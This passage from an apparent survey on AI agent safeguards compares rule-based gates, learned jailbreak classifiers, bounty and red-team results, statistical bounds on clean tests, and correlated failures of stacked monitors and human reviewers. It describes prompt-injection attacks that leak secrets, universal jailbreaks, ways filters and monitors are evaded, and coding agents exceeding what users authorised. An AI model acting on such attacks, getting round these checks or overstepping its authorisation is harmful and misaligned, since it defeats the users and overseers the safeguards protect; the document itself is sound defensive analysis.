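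Some attacks on customer service and travel agents aim only at the text of the reply. They succeeded in 30.2% of scored attempts with the gate and 41.0% without it. LeanGuard doesn't read replies, so the drop probably comes from side effects, such as refused calls that changed the conversation. A larger number of unscored attempts in these domains may also have contributed.

The medical results show the same boundary within one domain. The success rate of direct attacks that required a tool call, such as ordering unnecessary tests, fell to 0% in all three categories. In the other five categories, which include steering the diagnosis and ignoring an allergy, 21.4% to 37.0% of attacks still succeeded.

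A company could also check each reply before sending it, but that check would again be a text filter, and no record can be used to verify that a diagnosis is sound.

### Zero successes without a proof

SecureGARD recorded an attack success rate of 0% on three benchmarks, while LeanGuard let 5.9% of direct attacks through on DTap despite its theorem. The benchmarks differ, so these results don't establish which system is safer. LeanGuard's theorem covers every possible call under every written policy but no replies, while SecureGARD's score covers replies and everything else the benchmarks count, but only for the attacks in them.

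SecureGARD's log shows that actions serving an attacker's goal can run even when no attack succeeds. SecureGARD processes a tool's output to neutralise planted instructions before the agent reads it, and its gate then checks the calls the agent proposes. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The text processing changed something in 421 of them. In 38, the agent still proposed an action that served the attacker's goal. The gate rejected or postponed such an action in 13 attacks, and such an action ran in 26. One attack can involve several actions, so these counts overlap. None of the 26 attacks completed the attacker's goal.

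The gate therefore let most of the attack-related actions run, and the attacks failed for other reasons. An attacker who could see these logs would know which actions the gate lets through. If the 477 attacks were independent random draws from the attacks a company will face, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. However, these tests used the benchmarks' standard attacks, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random.

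The zero attack success rate also depended on which rules were in place. SecureGARD learns some of its rules from training examples on AgentDojo. Before it had learned them, 4.3% of attacks on another benchmark succeeded. When Xiong and colleagues removed the rule that every change must trace back to the user's request, attack success on AgentDojo rose to 1.7%.

The gate in *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph of which inputs influenced which tool calls and checks it for forbidden flows, such as private data reaching an outside address. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success to 3% and lowered task success by about 1%, a far better balance than in the reruns of CaMeL and Progent. Wang and colleagues describe the system as "insensitive to adaptive attacks", but a low attack success rate on a benchmark can't establish that, especially since the gate has to infer some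 of the links in its graph and an attacker could try to mislead the inference.

### Comparing the claims

LeanGuard's theorem and CaMeL's argument are about different things, so neither can serve as a yardstick for the other. Dongol proposes a definition that could apply to many defences. Take two runs of an agent in which an attacker supplies the same text and only the user's secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, differ. Let Act be what the attacker supplies and Obs what the attacker observes. The runs leak the difference between σ₁ and σ₂ if

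Act(run₁) = Act(run₂) and Obs(run₁) ≠ Obs(run₂)

Some leaks are part of the agent's job. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, so it couldn't work if all leaks were banned. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a *reference agent* with the same plan and gate, but whose model never obeys planted instructions. An agent is *relatively secure* if any secrets an attacker can distinguish by using it are ones they could also distinguish by using the reference agent, perhaps with a different message.

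If a planted instruction makes the assistant send the calendar to an attacker, the assistant still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the instruction also makes it send a password reset code, it no longer counts as relatively secure, because no message would make the reference agent do that.

Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if, as soon as it reads outside text, the gate permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. When the agent attempts an injected call, the gate silently refuses it and the reference agent waits, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. Claude Code helped to write the proofs, and Isabelle, a proof checker, verified them.

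In 2025, researchers demonstrated the kind of attack this prevents. A planted issue in a public GitHub repository led a coding agent to copy private data into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). In Dongol's model of the incident, an agent that loses access to the pull-request tool when it reads the issue can't leak the data this way. It also can't open a pull request to fix the issue, which may be what the user wanted.

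A real attacker might get around the theorem's conditions. Each injection must be a single call, and the model must obey at moments fixed in advance, so whether it obeys can't depend on a secret it has read. The attacker must also see only the content and order of messages, not their timing.

The definition is also lenient in two ways. First, the reference agent runs under the same gate, so a gate that refuses every call passes, and testers have to measure lost tasks separately. Second, if an agent's job is to tell callers whether a guessed PIN is right, an injection that makes it read out the whole PIN doesn't violate relative security, because for any two PINs, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this agent, and the theorem about withdrawing tools also holds for that version.

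Progent's rules are what Dongol calls *absolute* policies, since they judge the agent's behaviour against a fixed standard rather than a reference agent. LeanGuard's rules also fit this description. An agent can obey an absolute policy and still leak a secret. Suppose the gate allows an agent to fetch only one web address, a newsletter. An injection could make the agent fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and try the attacker's page otherwise. The gate blocks the attacker's page, so every call that runs follows the rule, but anyone who can see whether the agent fetched the newsletter learns whether the secret is 0.

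The calendar assistant can also be relatively secure while breaking a rule. This happens when it sends the calendar to someone who never asked for a meeting, and a rule limits the calendar to people who did.

Dongol's theorems don't apply to LeanGuard as Sankar and colleagues tested it. The theorems require a plan fixed before the agent reads any outside text, but the agents in that test chose each call as they went along. The theorems also exclude models that choose when to obey based on the gate's responses, and LeanGuard is designed to send the model its reasons for a refusal.

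LeanGuard ties each confirmation to an exact call, and one of Dongol's small examples does support that choice. If a user approves the next e-mail without fixing its content, an injection can use up that approval by sending a secret. If the approval covers only one exact message, the attacker receives only messages the user approved. Even then, in Dongol's model, an attacker who can measure when messages are sent may learn whether a secret matches the approved text, because an injected copy of the message goes out slightly earlier than the planned one.

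## What can be promised of a filter that is itself learned?

A company has to judge what a medical agent's replies mean to catch misleading ones, and at the scale of a chat service it needs a trained model to do this. People can still write and edit the policy as a list of rules, but a learned scorer applies it.

### From written rules to a refusal

A typical filter stack has a classifier on each side of the chat model. The input classifier scores how likely the user's message is to be a forbidden request. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the chat model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer in the same way. With a lower threshold, the system catches more forbidden text but also refuses more innocent users.

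The stack decides on these two scores alone, so no promise about the content of the answers holds for every possible score. A developer can at most make claims about how often the filter fails or how much work it takes to make it fail.

The best-documented stack is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its filter is built from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the chat model may and may not help with. For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known attacks. Sharma and colleagues train the classifiers on all of these examples and a large pool of innocent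 questions.

An administrator can read the constitution in a few minutes, but the classifiers don't use its text when they classify a message. They apply whatever they learned from the examples, and there is no proof that their classifications follow the constitution.

After each token (a word or part of a word) that the chat model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The first estimate above the threshold stops the answer, even if later estimates would have been low. To match this, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed what they graded during training from the classifier's current estimate to its highest estimate so far.

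The developers chose the thresholds for their deployable version by first limiting wrongful refusals, for example to at most 5% of single questions from a public collection of chats. Among the thresholds within those limits, they took the ones that caught the most test attacks. They therefore accepted whatever level of protection those limits allowed.

### The prototype and the public demonstration

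Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets forbidden answers to nearly all questions in a field. They set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 per report. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answer from a model without safeguards.

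About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

One report did seem to contain answers to everything, but the learned output classifier had worked. The fault was in the deterministic software around it, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

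This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with better-calibrated thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that chance could explain, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The paper's abstract reports the low refusal rate alongside thousands of hours of human testing, but the testers spent those hours on the prototype, not the later version.

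In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight. On the last two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that participants could see at once from its grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and that it didn't repair the classifiers during the week. A real attacker, however, may have longer than a week.

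### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the classifier system to include an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the question and answer together. The earlier output classifier evaluated only the answer, but some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the question.

This made the filter require more computation, so they added a lighter first stage. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model already produces as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The probe scores every conversation and passes the most suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score for those conversations is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades to a 2001 method for finding objects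 in images, in which a quick check discarded most of the picture.

Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to flag the harmless beginning too. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, and averaged its output over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

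Paid attackers tested four designs. The table counts an attack as a "high-risk" break if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Traffic refused | Extra computation (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
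| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade without probe | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk break took its finder 30 hours.

The clearest gain is in computation. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the chat model's computation, the new one would add less than 1%. The new design refused 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design. They compare it instead with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the gain look larger. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

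An attack that gets past the filter can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two of the attacks that had worked against the earlier design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. They don't find this very reassuring, since the gap between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

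### Other systems in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of this work, reports universal jailbreaks in every system tested. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Systems differ greatly, and AISI, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, says the differences usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences.

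*GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a 2026 article in The Decoder, reports that AISI's expert testers needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the public record does not show whether the update worked.

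OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this gain to the training of the chat model itself, which works alongside separate classifiers. The system card for Astra (the safety report that accompanies the model) adds that the company retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks. Retesting can confirm that the old attacks no longer work, but it doesn't search for new ones.

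Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, describes cyber classifiers that pass flagged conversations to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. On cyber tasks Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, so the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging. But if the classifier misses an attacker's request, the request goes to Fable 5, the stronger model.

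Classifiers can frequently flag legitimate technical work. The commentator thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the rate at which Anthropic's classifiers triggered on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5, while measured robustness changed little. Anthropic doesn't rely on classifiers alone. The contents of its risk report also list offline monitoring, a bug bounty and a rapid-response programme.

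### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts against a filter and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of this clean result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If a filter fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a tester who sees no failures can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. For any large number n of trials without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n.

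A bound of 0.3% leaves plenty of room for an attacker. A filter with p at 0.1% would come through the 1,000-attempt test cleanly 37% of the time. Against someone who makes 2,000 independent attempts, it would fail at least once with probability

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

To show with 95% confidence that 2,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance of success, the tester would need about 600,000 clean trials.

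The same arithmetic applies to hours. If testers like those in Anthropic's 2025 programme found a universal jailbreak once per 1,600 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. It was therefore not surprising that a different group found one in the public demonstration after some 3,700 hours.

At the 2025 design's rate, the 198,000 attempts in the 2026 table would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage cascade's rate, that chance would have been about 50%. So the test gives moderate evidence that the production system is harder to break than the 2025 design, and almost none that it is harder to break than the cascade. The tests also differed in their bounty rules, questions and guarded models, and a rate per attempt falls if testers send more hopeless attempts.

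All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent draws with the same chance of success. Consider two filters that each let through 0.1% of attempts:

- With the first filter, chance decides every attempt separately. Someone who tries the same request 2,000 times succeeds with a probability of 86%.
- With the second filter, one request in a thousand always gets through and the others never do. Someone who repeats the same request 2,000 times still succeeds with a probability of only 0.1%.

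An adaptive attacker fits neither description. They learn from each refusal, so their chance of success rises with each attempt, and they can reuse a universal jailbreak, once found, until someone repairs the filter. Neither figure is a guarantee, because for such an attacker the 0.3% could be far too low and the 86% could be wrong in either direction.

Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade withstood 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme without a universal jailbreak. If those attempts had been independent draws, the success rate would be below about one in 190,000, with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to the bounty's participants. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

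Adaptive testing has defeated many published learned defences, which led Dong and colleagues to warn of an endless cycle of attack and repair. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation lets attackers make many attempts with little effort, so defences that rely on attackers giving up become weaker.

### What rare failures cost

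A company can accept some failures if they cost little. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the cost. Let α be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary then obtains a forbidden output, and λ the least that such an output costs. If no use has a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in 1,000 is hostile, 5% of hostile uses succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50 per use. A service with a million uses a year would lose at least $50 million a year on average.

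In this example, a forbidden output gets through in one of every 20,000 uses, and reporting only that overall rate would make the filter look excellent. The bound holds regardless of the filter's average error on ordinary traffic, because α, σ and λ describe the hostile uses directly.

The formula's result depends on three assumed quantities, none of which Amer and colleagues derive. σ is the hardest to know. A test estimates it for the attackers who took part, and a universal jailbreak can push it towards 1, which would raise the loss in the example from $50 to $1,000 per use. α also changes, because a filter that has become easy to beat attracts more people who want to beat it. Amer and colleagues also note that even a σ of zero for one adversary doesn't make the filter sound, because another adversary may do better.

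A rule layer can limit λ even when nobody knows σ. If the hostile output is a request for a refund, and a rule caps each refund at $500, the loss from hostile uses is at most 0.001 × 1 × $500, or 50 cents per use, even if every attack succeeds. A company can't cap the harm from a dangerous text in this way, because it loses control of the text once a user has read it. For such texts, the argument has to rely mostly on the estimate of σ.

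### Certificates for small changes

Dong and colleagues would like to replace the cycle of attack and repair with proofs of *certified robustness*, which means that a filter's verdict on a given text stays the same under every change of a stated kind and size. When they surveyed existing guardrails in 2024, they found that these seldom offered such proofs. They point to two kinds of work that do, a safety filter for prompts by Kumar and colleagues and methods that make random changes to a prompt and take a majority vote.

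A certificate against added text is easy to build. Suppose the filter checks each message as written, along with the 20 shorter versions made by removing one to 20 words from the end, and blocks the message if it flags any version. If an attacker adds up to 20 words to the end of a harmful request that the filter flags, one of the versions it checks is the original request, so it will block the message whatever the added words are.

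The filter has to make 21 checks instead of one, and each check is another chance to flag an innocent message. If a single check wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent messages and the errors were independent, 21 checks would flag about 2%, though the real increase would probably be smaller because the versions of a message resemble each other. Protecting against words inserted anywhere requires far more checks. For a 100-word message with up to three inserted words, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions.

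A majority vote can protect against replaced words. Suppose a program makes many copies of a 100-word message, each keeping ten words chosen at random and blanking out the rest. The filter judges every copy, and the majority decides. If an attacker replaces any three words, the share of copies that contain none of them is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 72.7%

The verdict on those copies can't change, so the attacker can affect at most 27.3% of the votes. If the filter flagged at least 78% of the copies before the change, it still flags more than half, and the message stays blocked. The program would estimate these shares from a finite number of copies, which adds a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The filter would also have to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words, which means many harmful messages would never get a certificate.

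Both proofs hold against any attacker who stays within the limit, even one who knows exactly how the filter works, so they promise more than a red-team result does. An attacker can escape the guarantee by exceeding the limit, with a 21st word or a complete rewrite. The method suits images better than text. Changing a few pixels rarely alters what a picture shows and a large change usually does, but someone can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning. A certificate also covers only changes within the limit to a text that the filter already judges correctly, so none applies if the filter doesn't recognise the attacker's request in its plainest form.

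### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

A conformal guarantee applies to a population of texts, not to small changes to one text. Scarbro and colleagues used conformal prediction to build sets of possible positions for a robot. A text filter can use the same idea to choose its threshold.

Suppose a company has collected 999 forbidden texts and wants the filter to miss at most 1% of such texts. It scores all of them with the classifier and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The filter blocks everything that scores at or above the threshold. If the next forbidden text comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest ten places, a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

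The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier gets the same guarantee. But a poor classifier needs a threshold so low that the filter also blocks a great many innocent texts, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many. Ray's bound on missed violations can also require the filter to block everything, and one way this happens is when the sample is too small. With fewer than 99 examples, the company can guarantee a 1% miss rate only by blocking every text.

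As with Ray's bound, an adversary breaks the assumption about the source, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. It requires that the new text and the sample texts be equally likely to have appeared in any order. An attacker who deliberately looks for low-scoring texts makes the new text more likely to rank near the bottom. Certified robustness covers deliberate changes up to a limit, but a conformal guarantee covers none, because even a small edit chosen to lower the score breaks exchangeability. The company can add the attacker's texts to its sample and recalculate the threshold, but the new guarantee covers only attackers who keep behaving like the last one.

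The 1% is also an average over all the kinds of text in the sample. Suppose 2% of the examples concern one unusual topic, and the filter misses half of these and nothing else. Its overall miss rate is still the promised 1%, but an attacker who asks only about that topic succeeds half the time, without special skill at deceiving classifiers. In the example with losses of $1 million, a σ of 1% would give an expected loss of at least $10 per use, but this attacker's 50% gives $500.

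## Do stacked layers multiply protection?

Two filters may be stacked so that each misses 1% of the forbidden texts it would see on its own. If the second filter does as well on texts that got past the first as on any others, only 1% of 1%, or one forbidden text in 10,000, gets through both. The argument for stacking is that miss rates multiply when errors are independent, so a few mediocre checks can together make a very good one.

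*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, applies the argument to seven layers by assuming that they fail independently, an assumption it calls idealised. It reasons that the layers should fail on different inputs because they come from fields as different as cryptography and aviation safety. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter for what a coding agent reads and a classifier for what the agent does, and makes the more cautious claim that "the two layers compound". The post reports error rates for the classifier but no joint rate for the two layers.

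### A test on 560 dangerous actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measures how often gates on agent actions fail together. The study covers 1,119 labelled actions, such as shell commands and database queries, and a gate should block 560 of them. The rule layer comes from AgentTrust, Yang's own system, and compares an action's text with 174 patterns. Four LLM judges assessed the same actions: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang hid each action's description from the judges because many descriptions revealed the threat.

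The table compares two pairs of layers. It counts a request for human review as a catch.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying the two layers' individual rates gives about 0.014 (0.134 × 0.105) for the rules and Opus, very close to the observed rate. For the two judges, it gives about 0.011 (0.105 × 0.105), but the observed rate is almost five times as high.

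Haiku missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. Opus caught about 90% of dangerous actions overall, but only 30 of those 59. The rules did much better as a backup, catching 52 of the 59 actions that Opus missed.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of dangerous actions, they jointly miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives

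n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and n is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, n is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105), or about 1.31. (Yang's table has 1.32, from unrounded rates.) The two judges together are therefore worth about a third of a layer more than one.

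A value slightly above 2 means the layers missed fewer actions together than expected by chance. With only seven joint misses, this could easily be luck, and the 95% interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48. The interval for the two judges, 1.16 to 1.49, lies entirely below that range.

The measure can mislead when one layer is much weaker than the other. Yang also tested a list of 50 banned patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, this list would score at least 1.83 even if it caught nothing that the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score beside each result. This minimum is 1.06 for the rules paired with Opus and 1.00 for Haiku paired with Opus, so those two results are easy to interpret.

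The other pairs followed the same pattern. When Yang counted requests for human review as misses, the six pairs of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, and the four pairs that combined rules with a judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together were worth 1.65 layers.

The results for Opus cover two models, because Yang requested Opus 5 but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. The rules' misses showed little correlation with either model's misses.

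These results don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. Before collecting the Claude verdicts used here, Yang decided to count the rules and a judge as independent only if the odds of the rules missing an action differed by less than a factor of two between actions the judge missed and actions it caught. None of the four pairs met this criterion. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with any odds ratio from 0.31 to 10. Yang concludes only that the test found no dependence.

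### Why judges miss the same actions

LLM judges also share mistakes on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would have all been wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

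Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel is worth. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If the average correlation stayed the same, even a very large panel would be worth no more than about 2.6 votes (1 / 0.391). These figures measure the information in a set of votes, so they are not comparable with Yang's equivalent layers.

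Using judges from several companies doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions. It scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with the other judges, about the same as two Claude models together, and 1.83 when paired with the rules.

The judges may share blind spots because their developers train them in similar ways. But even filters that have nothing in common can fail together when the same texts are hard for both. The filter in the earlier example misses half of the forbidden texts on one unusual topic, or 1% of all forbidden texts, and nothing else. If a second filter has the same weakness, multiplying their miss rates predicts that 0.01% of forbidden texts will get past both. Yet even if the filters err independently within the topic, a quarter of its texts get past both, which is 0.5% of all forbidden texts and 50 times the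 prediction.

Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap comes from the difficulty of the actions. The figure depends on how Yang scored requests for review and which other layers Yang used to decide whether an action was difficult. The data can't show whether a judge trained in a very different way would fail on different actions.

### What another layer adds

Companies usually compare gates by their accuracy when tested alone. To see whether that accuracy predicts a gate's value in a stack, Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that the set missed but an added layer caught. The totals below sum the counts from all four sets, so the same action can count more than once. Requests for human review count as misses.

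| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 banned patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rules added almost four times as many catches as the judge did. The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but added no catches to the stack. Nearly all of that improvement was on the set of cloud actions, where the four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught.

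A different set of rules might fill gaps. Accuracy also matters, since the list of banned patterns missed most things and added little. To find out what a layer contributes, a company has to test it on the actions its existing layers miss.

### What is "send to a human" worth?

A gate that asks for human review neither allows the action nor stops it. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges each asked on 2 to 17. Yang lists five conclusions that depend on how the test scores these requests.

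| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

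Yang describes all five conclusions as reversed, although some only became weaker or stronger. The change in the first row is large enough to affect a purchase, because GPT-5.5 is either by far the most accurate judge or an ordinary one, depending on what happens after its requests for help.

Yang had no data on human reviewers, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's requests, one of which the organisers replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

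The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so about 85% would have run if the classifier had sent them to the testers for a decision. The testers did even worse as a backup, catching only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so 110 got past both.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. Reviewers may also look more carefully at a command when they know a classifier has flagged it. Even so, the results don't support a test that counts every request for review as a catch.

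The testers became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how such fatigue could affect a gate. The simulated reviewer makes no errors in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 42% when the gate sent 64% of all actions to this reviewer, and rose to 57% when it sent all of them. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agent actions.

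### Outside the rules' home ground

Yang's 560 dangerous actions come from three sets. In two of the sets, the rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions. Yang had tuned the rules on one of these sets and added rules after using the other to find gaps. The third set covers cloud services, databases and software supply chains, which the rules weren't written for. The rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%.

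No attacker disguised these actions, so a company could see the same fall in performance just by connecting its agent to a new service. If the rules still failed independently of the judge, they would let through about half of what the judge missed, compared with about one in eight across all three sets.

The pattern was also weaker on actions from outside Yang's project. On 558 pieces of risky code from RedCode, a public benchmark, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%, again counting requests for review as misses. Pairing the rules with a judge gave results only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-perfect multiplication in the main test may depend on the actions Yang chose.

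### An average gives no protection against a chosen attack

A miss rate is an average over a list of actions. It is a reasonable guide to how often layers will miss an agent's honest mistakes, because nobody chooses those mistakes to get past the layers. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which a coding agent exceeded what its user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. The sample is small, but it is the right kind of evidence for how well the classifier catches honest mistakes.

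An average miss rate doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker can choose the action. The rules and Opus together missed seven of Yang's 560 dangerous actions, an average of 1.3%. An attacker who found one of the seven could use it repeatedly and would succeed nearly every time if Opus kept giving the same verdict. Even the full stack of rules and four judges missed two actions.

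Yang did not test an adaptive attacker and points out that anyone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Against such actions, the pair's miss rate returns to the 10.5% that Opus has alone. The attacker could also try to mislead Opus, and the red-team results for learned filters give little reason to expect that the 10.5% would hold.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used attacks that adapt to the defence. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, and tried to get it to answer 100 harmful requests. Their main attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards and 2% of the time against all seven. Nearly all of that protection came from one safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests. The other six together reduced the success rate only to 57%.

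The strong safeguard's result also depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of the main attacks when tested alone, but 19% of attacks from another program that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, although no single safeguard refused more than 39.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that testing layers separately makes a stack look safer than it is. When they attacked each of the six weaker safeguards separately, 47% of requests succeeded against every one, compared with 57% when they attacked all six together. But random variation in the attack could explain much of this gap. By their figures, two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, but both succeed on only about 67%, so treating the runs as tests of two separate layers would make even the unprotected model look safer than it is.

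A veto that holds in every case doesn't depend on these averages. If any layer can refuse an action, a stack never misses more than its best layer does. For example, if a gate checks the amount of every refund and refuses those above $500, no refund above that limit gets through the stack. This is true no matter how correlated the other layers' errors are, and even if the attacker knows the whole design.

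Yang's rule layer gives the same kind of guarantee only for the patterns it blocks, and it did not block 13.9% of the dangerous actions in the test.

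## Does the guarantee survive a change to the rules?

A company that finds a gap in its rule layer can usually close it the same day, but the next edit can open a new one. Most guarantees cover only the version of the rules that was checked. LeanGuard's theorem still holds after any edit, but the gate will also enforce any mistakes the edit introduces.

### How edits go wrong

Consider a shop whose agent can look up customers and pay refunds. Any of these small edits could break its rules:

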